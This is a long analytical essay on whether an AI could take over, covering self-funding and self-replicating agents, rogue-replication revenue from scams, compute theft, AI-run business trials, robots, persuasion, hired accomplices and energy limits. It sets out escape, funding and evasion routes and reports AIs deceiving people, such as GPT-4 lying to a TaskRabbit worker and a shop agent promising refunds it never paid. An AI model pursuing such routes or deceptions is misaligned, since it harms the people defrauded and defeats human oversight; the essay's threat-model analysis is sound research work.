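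The horizon has grown quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far the newest models exceed that. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 12 hours to 96 in a year, and the multiplier for the three-week task would be only 2.4. A calculation that shows a long plan to be far too expensive can therefore be out of date within a year. However, METR measured these horizons mostly on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they would probably be shorter for work where nobody defines success for the agent.

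### An AI that pays its own way

In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), Qu, Zhao and colleagues describe how an agent could become independent of its human sponsor in stages. Ordinary agents stop when the sponsor stops paying. At the second stage, an agent holds its own money and earns at least as much as it spends on its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The company that hosts it can still turn it off, however much money it has. At the third stage, the agent rents new machines and starts copies on them faster than anyone can remove the old ones. At the last stage, it also changes its own methods when markets or defences change.

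An agent has no legal identity, so it would have trouble opening a bank account. Qu and colleagues expect it to use a cryptocurrency wallet, which belongs to whoever has the key. They name services that already accept cryptocurrency as payment for AI models and servers.

Covering its costs would keep such an agent running, but growth requires a surplus large enough to pay for more copies. Suppose each copy earns *i* dollars a day and costs *u* dollars a day to run, and that a further copy costs *k* dollars to set up. A population of *N* copies has a daily surplus of *N*(*i* − *u*), which pays for *N*(*i* − *u*)/*k* new copies. If it also loses a share *m* of its copies each day, it grows at the daily rate

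(*i* − *u*) ÷ *k* − *m*

Suppose a small model runs on one rented GPU for $60 a day, and setting up a new copy costs $1,800 because the server's owner wants a month's rent as a deposit. The table shows how long the number of copies takes to double if they reinvest their whole surplus.

| Income per copy per day | Growth per day | Doubling time | Doubling time with daily losses of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
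| $60 | 0 | Never | Shrinks |
| $70 | 0.6% | 125 days | Shrinks |
| $120 | 3.3% | 21 days | 208 days |
| $240 | 10% | 7 days | 10 days |

A population that earned $120 per copy and lost none would need about seven months to grow from one copy to a thousand. Growth depends as much on the setup cost as on the surplus. Many cloud companies bill by the hour and ask for no deposit. If a new copy cost only $120 to set up, even the copies earning $70 a day would double in about eight days. Copies on these servers would also be easier to remove, because the companies can easily close an account.

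Qu and colleagues cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and brought in about $200 in one week, which would be less than half the $420 weekly rent of one GPU. They also cite a claim by the company MiniMax that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations. At that price, the agent would have had about $32 left after a week and would have needed over a year to save $1,800. A second blogging agent would then have competed with the first for the same readers.

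Competition is a more general problem for the growth condition, since income per copy tends to fall as the population grows. If the copies share a market worth a fixed amount, the population stops growing when its upkeep costs that much. In honest work, the copies would also compete with legal agents that run on the same or better models and whose owners can buy computing power in bulk, sign contracts and appear in court. In a competitive market, prices fall towards the costs of the cheapest supplier, which is unlikely to be a fugitive AI renting servers under a false name.

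Crime may pay better, because most companies don't compete there. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examined how an AI whose weights had leaked or escaped might earn money, acquire computing power and hide its machines. Its best-known revenue estimate is for business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier or an executive to persuade a company to pay them. METR estimated that agents with 5 per cent of this market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It saw no decisive barrier to such agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of people.

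If the agents made $300 million a year, they could pay for about 13,700 GPUs at $21,900 a year each, somewhat fewer than Meta used to train Llama 3. The number of copies could be many times higher, because each GPU can serve several small ones. METR's estimate makes it plausible that an outlaw population could survive and become a serious criminal problem. It would need much more money to challenge the companies and states looking for it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year, which is over 130 times what the agents would make.

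Yang and Zhai (2025) expect in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* that agents built to survive on their own resources will remain unusual, because they are risky and have little economic use. That is a reasonable forecast for most companies, but one such agent might be enough to start a population. Qu and colleagues also describe how a developer could profit from building one, either by sharing a wallet with the agent's copies or by programming each copy to send back part of its surplus, like a tax. The developer could stop copies that share a wallet by emptying it, but copies that pay a tax would each keep enough money to continue without the developer.

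### Businesses run by AI

Trials of AI-run businesses show that agents are still far from earning a dependable surplus. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), the company Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. The models had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with $2,218 on average, while the one person who tried the same task ended with $844. But every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one, Claude stopped trading, mistook the daily fee for theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

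Newer models have done better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a full year, with about $8,000. Some of its methods were dishonest, such as promising customers refunds it never paid. Its profit was about $21 per simulated day. Even in real dollars, that would be slightly less than MiniMax's price of $24 a day and well below the rent of a GPU.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a real shop. In the first phase of *Project Vend* (2025), a copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. It let customers talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and at one point told people to pay into an account that did not exist. The shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to below $800. In a second phase, with newer models and stricter procedures, the shop largely stopped having loss-making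 weeks.

These shops relied heavily on people. Staff restocked the shelves, Anthropic provided the premises, and nobody charged the AI a commercial rate for its computing power. But many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed tricking the AI, and ordinary customers might have been easier to deal with.

Selling skilled work might bring in more than selling snacks. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects in areas such as game development and architecture. The best agent initially completed only 2.5 per cent of them to a professional standard. The agents of late 2026 are much stronger, but there is still no evidence that they can replace employees. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it applies to employees. Stanford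 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that agents still fail about a third of the time on structured benchmarks.

An AI doesn't need to be as good as an employee to make a profit. If it costs $1 an hour and completes one $50 job every 40 hours, it earns $10 more than it spends. But clients who receive the bad work from the other 39 hours will leave bad reviews, and the platform may close the account.

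### Computing power that others pay for

An AI attempting a takeover could avoid these costs by breaking into other people's servers and leaving the owners to pay. It would pay no rent, so by the growth condition it could expand on very little income or none.

Theft reduces the running cost *u* to almost nothing, but it raises the loss rate *m*. A thief that took over 14 GPUs would cost their owner about $840 a day, which would give the owner a good reason to investigate. If owners took ten days on average to recover a machine, the population would lose about 10 per cent of its copies a day. To grow, it would need each copy to capture more than one new machine every ten days. In the self-replication tests, agents captured a new machine in under an hour, but only against easy targets.

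An AI could buy computing power with stolen money, but banks can reverse transfers, and investigators can trace many cryptocurrency payments. Money is harder to recover once the AI has spent it, so the AI benefits from spending quickly. It then has to keep stealing from new victims, each of whom may call the police.

A willing sponsor offers an AI much more security. A criminal group might run an AI for profit, a government might use one against its enemies, and an enthusiast might want to see what happens. The sponsor could rent servers legally and deal with identity checks, and an AI with a rich enough sponsor would not have to make a profit. But the sponsor, much like the AI's developer before it, can stop paying or change the AI's instructions, so the AI has to keep the sponsor satisfied or deceived until it no longer needs the money.

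The largest budget an AI could reach is probably its developer's. One per cent of what Anthropic spends on computing would be about $400 million a year, more than the $300 million of scam income assumed above. An AI that could disguise its own projects as the company's work, as Karnofsky imagines, would not need to earn or steal anything, but it would be using the machines that its developer can most easily inspect and shut down. An AI that leaves its developer's machines loses this budget, and at the growth rates worked out here it could need months or years to replace even a small part of it.

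## Embodiment: acting on the physical world without a body

Even an AI with plenty of money and computing power is still software. Some critics of takeover scenarios argue that a system without a body can never become intelligent enough to take over. Others accept that it might be brilliant but point out that it would need effectors (robots, machines or people) to change the physical world. Advances in software could overcome the first objection without addressing the second.

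### Whether intelligence requires a body

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI might improve itself, generation by generation, until it far surpassed people. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2012) objected that intelligence develops through rich interaction between the senses, the muscles and the outside world, and so cannot arise in a closed system. If superhuman intelligence emerges, he expects it to be a "Global Brain", a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

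In *The Singularity*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers argues that if bodies and culture matter, developers can provide them. They could give the AI a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. His rough estimate for simulating a human mind allows an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment. That timeline still supports his conclusion, which concerns the next few centuries, but it gives little support to predictions of a takeover soon.

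Language models followed neither of these routes. They have no bodies, but they aren't closed systems, because they learned from an enormous record left by people who had bodies, and agents get feedback from every command they run. The best agents already complete software tasks that would take a skilled person hours. Heylighen could say that such systems already belong to the Global Brain, since they depend on human writing and upkeep. But he would then be conceding that software without a body can have many of the abilities described in the takeover argument.

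"Embodiment" is hard to define. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that a system is embodied by virtue of its continual effort to maintain and revise its body, including active resistance to destruction, rather than merely by having a body or moving it through space. By this standard, a program that cannot move might be more embodied than a walking robot, and an agent that kept finding new servers to run on might qualify. There is also very little evidence about what intelligence requires in general. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 proposed requirements, some of which concern grounding in bodily experience, but acknowledges that humans are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study.

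Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make an objection that resembles Heylighen's but rests on mathematics. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible, and they restate the case in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They reason that a computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model. Human intelligence comes from an organism in constant exchange with its natural and social surroundings, and nobody can build an adequate model of such a system. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence, whatever body the computer has.

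The technical core of the argument is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters. A player starts with $100, and each coin toss multiplies the money by 1.5 or by 0.6. The two factors average 1.05, so the average over many players grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, and the typical player has 52 cents.

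Machine learning also relies on averages, because training adjusts a model to reduce its average error on past examples. The usual mathematical guarantee of good performance holds only if future cases come from the same distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people keep producing situations that past examples do not cover.

Landgrebe and Smith reject two common replies. One is the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough neural network can imitate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. They answer that the theorem doesn't show how to find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function. The other reply is that the brain is a physical system and computers can simulate physical systems. As materialists, they accept that the brain is a physical system, but they object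 that a simulation would need the starting state of some 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure.

William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only a practical impossibility, given current mathematics. An AI without a guarantee of success may still succeed. People have no guarantee that their experience will fit tomorrow's problems, and they usually manage. An AI also doesn't have to reproduce a human being to outdo one at hacking or planning. A partial emulation can be enough for military purposes. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare AI to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather, and the Allied commanders chose the day of the Normandy landings with the help of a forecast.

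An earlier version of their argument made a claim that is easier to test. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that general AI is impossible because no mathematical model can capture human dialogue, and so no program can emulate it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI systems changed people's minds in written conversation more effectively than champion debaters did. Landgrebe and Smith could rightly say that a short political chat is far from the whole of human dialogue. They also distrust AI test scores, with some reason. When OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark, it found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. But Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and a live conversation with a stranger can't have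 leaked into the training data.

### Mueller's charge of omnipotence

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, puts more weight on effectors. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024) introduces a white paper in which he argues that the fear of human extinction rests on three fallacies: that a machine can have general intelligence, that it will have human-like motives such as self-preservation, and that superior calculation brings power. He developed the case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*.

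1. An AI can affect the physical world only through effectors. As Tess Malone puts it in a summary for Georgia Tech, AI cannot survive or act there on its own.
2. To overpower humanity, it would need effectors on an enormous scale. A few hijacked robots would not defeat armies and police forces.
3. It would have to obtain them in a world where others want the same resources. Its own purchases would push up prices, and rival AIs with other goals would stand in its way.
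4. Takeover accounts skip these difficulties. They treat superior intelligence as if it were "omnipotence".

Rising prices wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from buying parts in bulk. Suppose it tries to buy a tenth of the world's supply of electric motors, and each 1 per cent rise in price leads manufacturers to make 0.3 per cent more and other customers to buy 0.2 per cent fewer. The price then has to rise by about 10 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 20 per cent. A rich buyer could afford that, though everyone in the trade would want to know who was buying. Stealing the motors would avoid the expense but attract even more attention.

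Rival AIs could be a more serious obstacle. As AI spreads, companies and governments will presumably have more AI defenders like the one that helped catch the intruders at Hugging Face. How much they help depends on how independent they are. If most defenders run on the same few models as the attackers, they may overlook the same tricks, and in the worst case they may take the attackers' side.

The charge of omnipotence fits Bostrom's superintelligence, with its quick, cheap weapons, much better than Karnofsky's AI systems, which first need a base and human helpers. Mueller also said that misbehaviour by AI stays inside tests, but the attack on Hugging Face, seven months after his article, began in a test and reached another company's systems. However, the agents attacked computers and never controlled any equipment that could move physical objects.

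Mueller would regulate AI field by field instead of passing one general law. Doctors, for example, would oversee medical AI. The same approach could cover effectors. Rules for drone software or for companies that make DNA to order would limit what a hostile AI could do, and regulators would not have to measure how intelligent it was.

### Robots and the sense of touch

Robots are the most obvious way for an AI to act on the physical world, but few of them can do more than one kind of work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, nearly all of which stand in one place and repeat a narrow task. Humanoid robots, which are meant to do any job a person does, are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 of them in 2025. Their batteries also run down quickly. The Chinese manufacturer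 Unitree says its small G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge.

Robots' hands are a bigger problem than their batteries. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies have built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, writes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that engineers have been trying to make robot hands manipulate objects for over 65 years. The usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s, and the main alternative is a suction cup. Nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial use.

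Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope to solve this by training robots on videos of people at work. Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the important part of the signal. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had already turned language into symbols. No comparable technology exists for recording, transmitting or replaying touch.

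Touch also carries a lot of information. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Biologists have found 15 families of neurons involved in touch. A video shows where the fingers went but leaves out how hard they pressed and whether the object had started to slip.

To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes an experiment in Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled with the matches, failed to pick one up from the table, and needed four times as long.

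When people train robots by remote control, the robots get little or no information about force. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who estimates that this method allows a precision of one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. Holson has proposed a contest of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Brooks expects it to be more than ten years before anyone profitably uses humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

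He has a commercial interest, since he sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. His history of robot hands is strong evidence that the problem is hard, but a forecast of more than ten years is much less certain, because AI might speed up the research. Some laboratories are also collecting better data. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group has attached a robot hand to a glove, so the robot's touch sensors record what happens while a person guides its fingers.

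The woman in the match experiment did still light the match, using her eyes and whatever feeling remained in her hand. An AI might accept robots that take four times as long, especially if they could work at night. It could also avoid many of the difficult tasks by redesigning the work, as shippers have done with soft packages that suction cups can grip easily. Brooks's case is strongest against robots that must do existing human jobs in buildings made for people. An AI would need such robots if it had to take over existing factories quickly.

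Robots also can't be copied like software. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks on why machines that move real loads won't get cheaper by shrinking, as computer chips did. A robot that lifts a crate has to be big and strong enough to lift it. If today's machines are four times as large as necessary, their price might eventually fall to a quarter. A $100,000 robot would then cost $25,000, and an army of a million would still cost $25 billion, not counting electricity.

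### Persuading people

Since robots are scarce and clumsy, an AI attempting a takeover would probably have to act through people. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues best measure how well current AI can influence them. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, could spend about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

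| Human persuaders | Points gained, compared with a neutral chat | Further points gained by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This made no statistically significant difference to their results. No individual persuader reliably did better than the AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

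The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, so the result is not evidence of a mysterious power over human minds. The advantage may not carry over to telephone calls, where nobody can take in 300 words at once. But an AI, unlike a debater, can hold thousands of written conversations at the same time.

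In a further experiment, the AI was over three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This is more relevant to the takeover argument because people acted on what they had read. But giving to a famous charity is legal and quick, whereas an accomplice in a takeover might have to break the law, keep it secret for months and carry on when the requests became strange.

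People can also refuse. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 on an agent that put pressure on a software maintainer, who turned it down. An AI that needs only one accomplice can respond to a refusal by asking someone else. If one person in a thousand would agree to a suspicious request, an AI that asked 5,000 people would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But if one in a hundred reported the request, the same campaign would produce about 50 reports. The AI would do better to look for people who already had a reason to help, or to make the request look innocent.

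### Hiring people and using existing machines

Paying people is often simpler than persuading them. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had set up the test and helped the model with it. By 2026, agents needed less help because services such as RentAHuman let them book people directly for in-person errands.

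People hired by an AI don't have to know what the work is for. One could collect a parcel, another could rent a storage unit, and a third could connect some equipment, each believing that the client was an ordinary company. Criminal organisations already divide up work this way. The method suits tasks that look normal on their own, like most of the steps in setting up a small data centre. It suits fighting much less well, because soldiers can see whom they are attacking.

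Hired workers also differ from copies of an AI in ways that make a takeover harder. An AI can't duplicate a skilled electrician, and it has to wait while the electrician sleeps. Workers may quit as soon as the payments stop, or when they read in the news what they have been part of. They also talk to their families, keep receipts and can testify in court. The more workers an AI relies on, the more people can abandon or expose its plan. An AI could still direct a large human organisation, as dictators do, but dictators usually rely on loyal followers and a police force, which take years to build.

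An AI could also act through machines that people have already installed. Software controls much of the world's factory equipment, power supply and transport, so an intruder can do physical damage without owning a robot. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, altered the controllers of centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant and is thought to have wrecked about a thousand of them. The plant had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried the worm in on a USB stick.

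Stuxnet also shows the limits of this route. Its makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, needed detailed knowledge of one plant, and the worm could only make the centrifuges run badly. Machines designed for a fixed purpose are much more useful for sabotage than for building anything new. An AI could use them to threaten people or cause a disaster, but it would find it harder to use them to run a country.

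### Whether AI can teach practical skills

An AI that works through people may need them to do skilled work, and reading instructions doesn't guarantee that they can follow them. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses. Some could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group.

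These percentages are about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't rule out a considerable effect in either direction. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

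The 2025 trial used models from that summer, which were much weaker than those of late 2026, and no comparable results exist for newer models. The participants were also beginners, whereas an AI with money could hire a trained technician, who would need far less instruction. But the participants were willing volunteers in a properly equipped laboratory, which an AI would first have to arrange. The trial is decent evidence that knowledge alone did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers in 2025, but it provides little evidence about what an AI could do with experts.

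### Nanotechnology as a way round the problem

Some proponents of a fast takeover think a superintelligence would need people to do physical work for it only briefly, because it could design molecular machines to do that work instead. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularized the idea of molecular machines that build things atom by atom.

In 2008, Yudkowsky described a possible way for an AI to act on the physical world. The AI learns to predict how proteins fold and designs some that assemble themselves into simple machines. It emails the corresponding DNA sequences to companies that make DNA to order, then pays or deceives someone into mixing what arrives in the post. The simple machines then build better ones. Some suppliers already promised delivery within 72 hours, and Yudkowsky thought the whole process might take about a week. In a 2022 version, the process ends with diamond-like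 artificial bacteria that spread through the air and kill everyone at the same moment. He calls this a lower bound because a mind far better than his own would presumably find a more effective method.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued in the early 2000s that such machines were impossible because no mechanical fingers could place individual atoms. He said the fingers would be too thick and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his proposal did not involve such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated structures with molecular machines. Cells prove that some kind of nanotechnology works, but not that anyone can build the dry, diamond-like kind. So far researchers have managed little more than slowly moving single atoms with the tip of a microscope.

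The other dispute is about time, which matters more for a fast takeover. The physicist who writes as titotal argued in 2023 that even a superintelligence would need a long series of experiments, because simulations of molecules have to trade accuracy for speed. Yudkowsky answers that people vastly underestimate how much a better mind could infer from very little data. Neither side can test this claim about superintelligence directly, but progress on proteins since 2008 gives each some support. AI learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins much sooner than many biologists had expected, and it now helps to design new ones. But designers still make the candidate proteins in a laboratory, and many of the candidates fail.

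Suppose the plan has ten stages that must happen in order, and each round of ordering, mixing and testing takes a week. If a design works 20 per cent of the time and the AI tests one per round, each stage takes five weeks on average and the plan takes about a year. If the AI tests 20 different designs per round, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent, and the plan takes about ten weeks. An AI whose designs almost always worked would take about as long testing one per round. Neither greater intelligence nor more designs can bring the total below ten weeks unless the AI also shortens the rounds or skips stages, so the disagreement is about whether it could do either.

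Ten weeks would still count as a fast takeover. But the calculation assumes that the 20 designs fail independently, and they would all fail if the AI had misunderstood part of the chemistry they shared. The AI would then have to find the mistake by experiment, and it could not know in advance how many rounds that would take. Until the first machines worked, every round would also depend on a supplier filling the order and a person mixing the contents of the vials without asking too many questions.

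## Resource dependence: electricity, chips and the people who maintain them

An AI that had hired or deceived everyone it needed for an attack would still depend on many more people it had never contacted. They run power stations, repair cooling pumps and make chips, and most of them would help the AI just by doing their usual jobs.

### A day, a year and a decade

A data centre needs constant power and cooling. Its chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and they shut down within minutes without cooling. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by 2027 a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The load can also swing by more than half of capacity within a second, so operators install batteries to smooth it. If the grid fails, batteries carry the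 load until diesel generators start. The generators typically have fuel for a day or two before someone has to deliver more.

If machines failed at IBM's rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month and nobody repaired them, a site would lose between a fifth and almost half of its machines in the first year. After ten years, at most 9 per cent would still work. Pumps, filters, power lines and power stations also need maintenance.

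Over a decade, the AI therefore needs new chips. To make them, factories first turn very pure quartz from a few specialised mines into silicon wafers. Other factories then etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines, which are among the most complicated devices anyone makes. Each step depends on suppliers with their own mines, factories and skilled workers.

An AI would need much less just to keep running. The 14 GPUs that hold the trillion-parameter model would draw about 20 kilowatts, including their servers and cooling. In a sunny place, roughly 500 square metres of solar panels could supply that, with batteries for the night. The installation might run for months without anyone visiting, but it could not make new GPUs.

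### What is in short supply

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, and 485 in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. Consumption by AI-focused sites rose by 50 per cent in 2025. The IEA expects all data centres together to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle was the largest site by power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts.

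Expansion is running into equipment shortages. *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (The Vanguard USA) covers the turbines used in gas power stations. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives survey results for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity on its way to users.

| Equipment | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Over five years from order to delivery for some models |
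| Smaller gas turbines | 18 to 36 months |
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average |
| Transformers that connect power stations to the grid | 144 weeks on average |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | Shortage until at least the end of 2027 (IEA) |

A data centre takes one to three years to build, but the power stations and lines that supply it can take around a decade, the head of Hitachi Energy told Mint in *Power equipment makers struggle to keep pace with India’s data centre boom*. Shortages of power equipment may get worse. According to a Johns Hopkins University study reported in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), the American supply of transformers is expected to fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030.

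Some developers try to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas power stations. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, reports American plans for 47 gigawatts of this capacity. Only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building, according to the IEA. A reliable supply also requires 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the site needs. Private power stations are still exposed to equipment shortages because they use many of the same parts as public ones, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*. In its disruption scenarios, the US would have 7 to 31 per cent less generating capacity available in 2030 than without the extra delays.

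An AI building a large base of its own would have to join these queues. Gas turbine prices reached about $3,000 per kilowatt in early 2026, so a gigawatt of capacity would cost about $3 billion, or ten years of the scam income assumed in the section on cost. The shortages would matter much less if the AI took over data centres that already have power.

Existing data centres would still not be enough to run Karnofsky's 300 million copies. The copies would require 80 million GPUs, which would draw 112 gigawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. That is twice the average consumption of all the world's data centres in 2025, though data centres are projected to consume nearly that much in 2030. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed.

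### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from today's kind of chips would need far more electricity than civilisation produces. They calculate its power demand as

*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

- *E*(brain) is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
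- *f* is the number of times more energy computers need than brains for the same work.
- *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the system has to beat.
- *s* is the margin by which it has to beat them. They choose 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result depends almost entirely on *f*. Stiefel and Coggan derive it from Switzerland's Blue Brain Project, which simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, so at that rate a human brain with 100 billion neurons would take 2.7 gigawatts. They conclude that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient than the simulation, although 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is only about a quarter of that. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so they multiply 9 × 10⁸ by 30,000 to get *f* = 2.7 × 10¹³.

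If *G* is 8 billion, the whole human population, the system would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. A system that had to beat only one person would still need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The arithmetic depends on the premises that equal intelligence requires equal computation and that a detailed brain simulation shows how much. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine need not copy the brain's biology, and allow that leaving out the detail might reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000. But a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy points out that the most efficient way to perform a task may be nothing like the brain's. A pocket calculator multiplies large numbers with far less energy than a person does, so an estimate based on simulating the person's neurons would be far too high.

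### Landauer's limit

Physics offers a way to test the premise. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.02 electronvolts. Ordinary computers constantly erase bits as they overwrite old results with new ones, and each erasure uses at least this much energy.

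At body temperature, a 12-watt brain can erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits per second. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, a Blue Brain simulation of a whole human brain would need about 4.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations per second to run in real time. That is over 100 times the brain's maximum number of bit erasures, and each operation normally erases dozens of bits. Unless the brain computes while erasing almost nothing, the simulation must do far more computation than the brain does.

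In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), the physicist David Wolpert calls Landauer's limit a strong concern for anyone who thinks that replicating the brain takes much more than 10²² operations per second. He expects the true figure to be far lower, because neurons use complicated machinery to send a single bit. *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), also from Open Philanthropy, reports that Riedel, another physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain comes anywhere near the limit.

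Today's chips are much further from the minimum energy needed to erase information. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Erasing both 16-bit inputs would take at least 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, so the chip uses over seven million times the minimum.

A more realistic value for *f* gives very different results. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the AI researcher Jacob Cannell estimates that a 2021 GPU performs roughly as many operations per second as a brain but uses about 30 times the power. The table applies Stiefel and Coggan's formula with different values, but keeps the 12 watts and the margin of 3.

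| *f* | People to beat | Power needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 × 10¹³ | 8 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W | 2 per cent of the Sun's output |
| 2.7 × 10¹³ | 1 | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 800 times US generating capacity |
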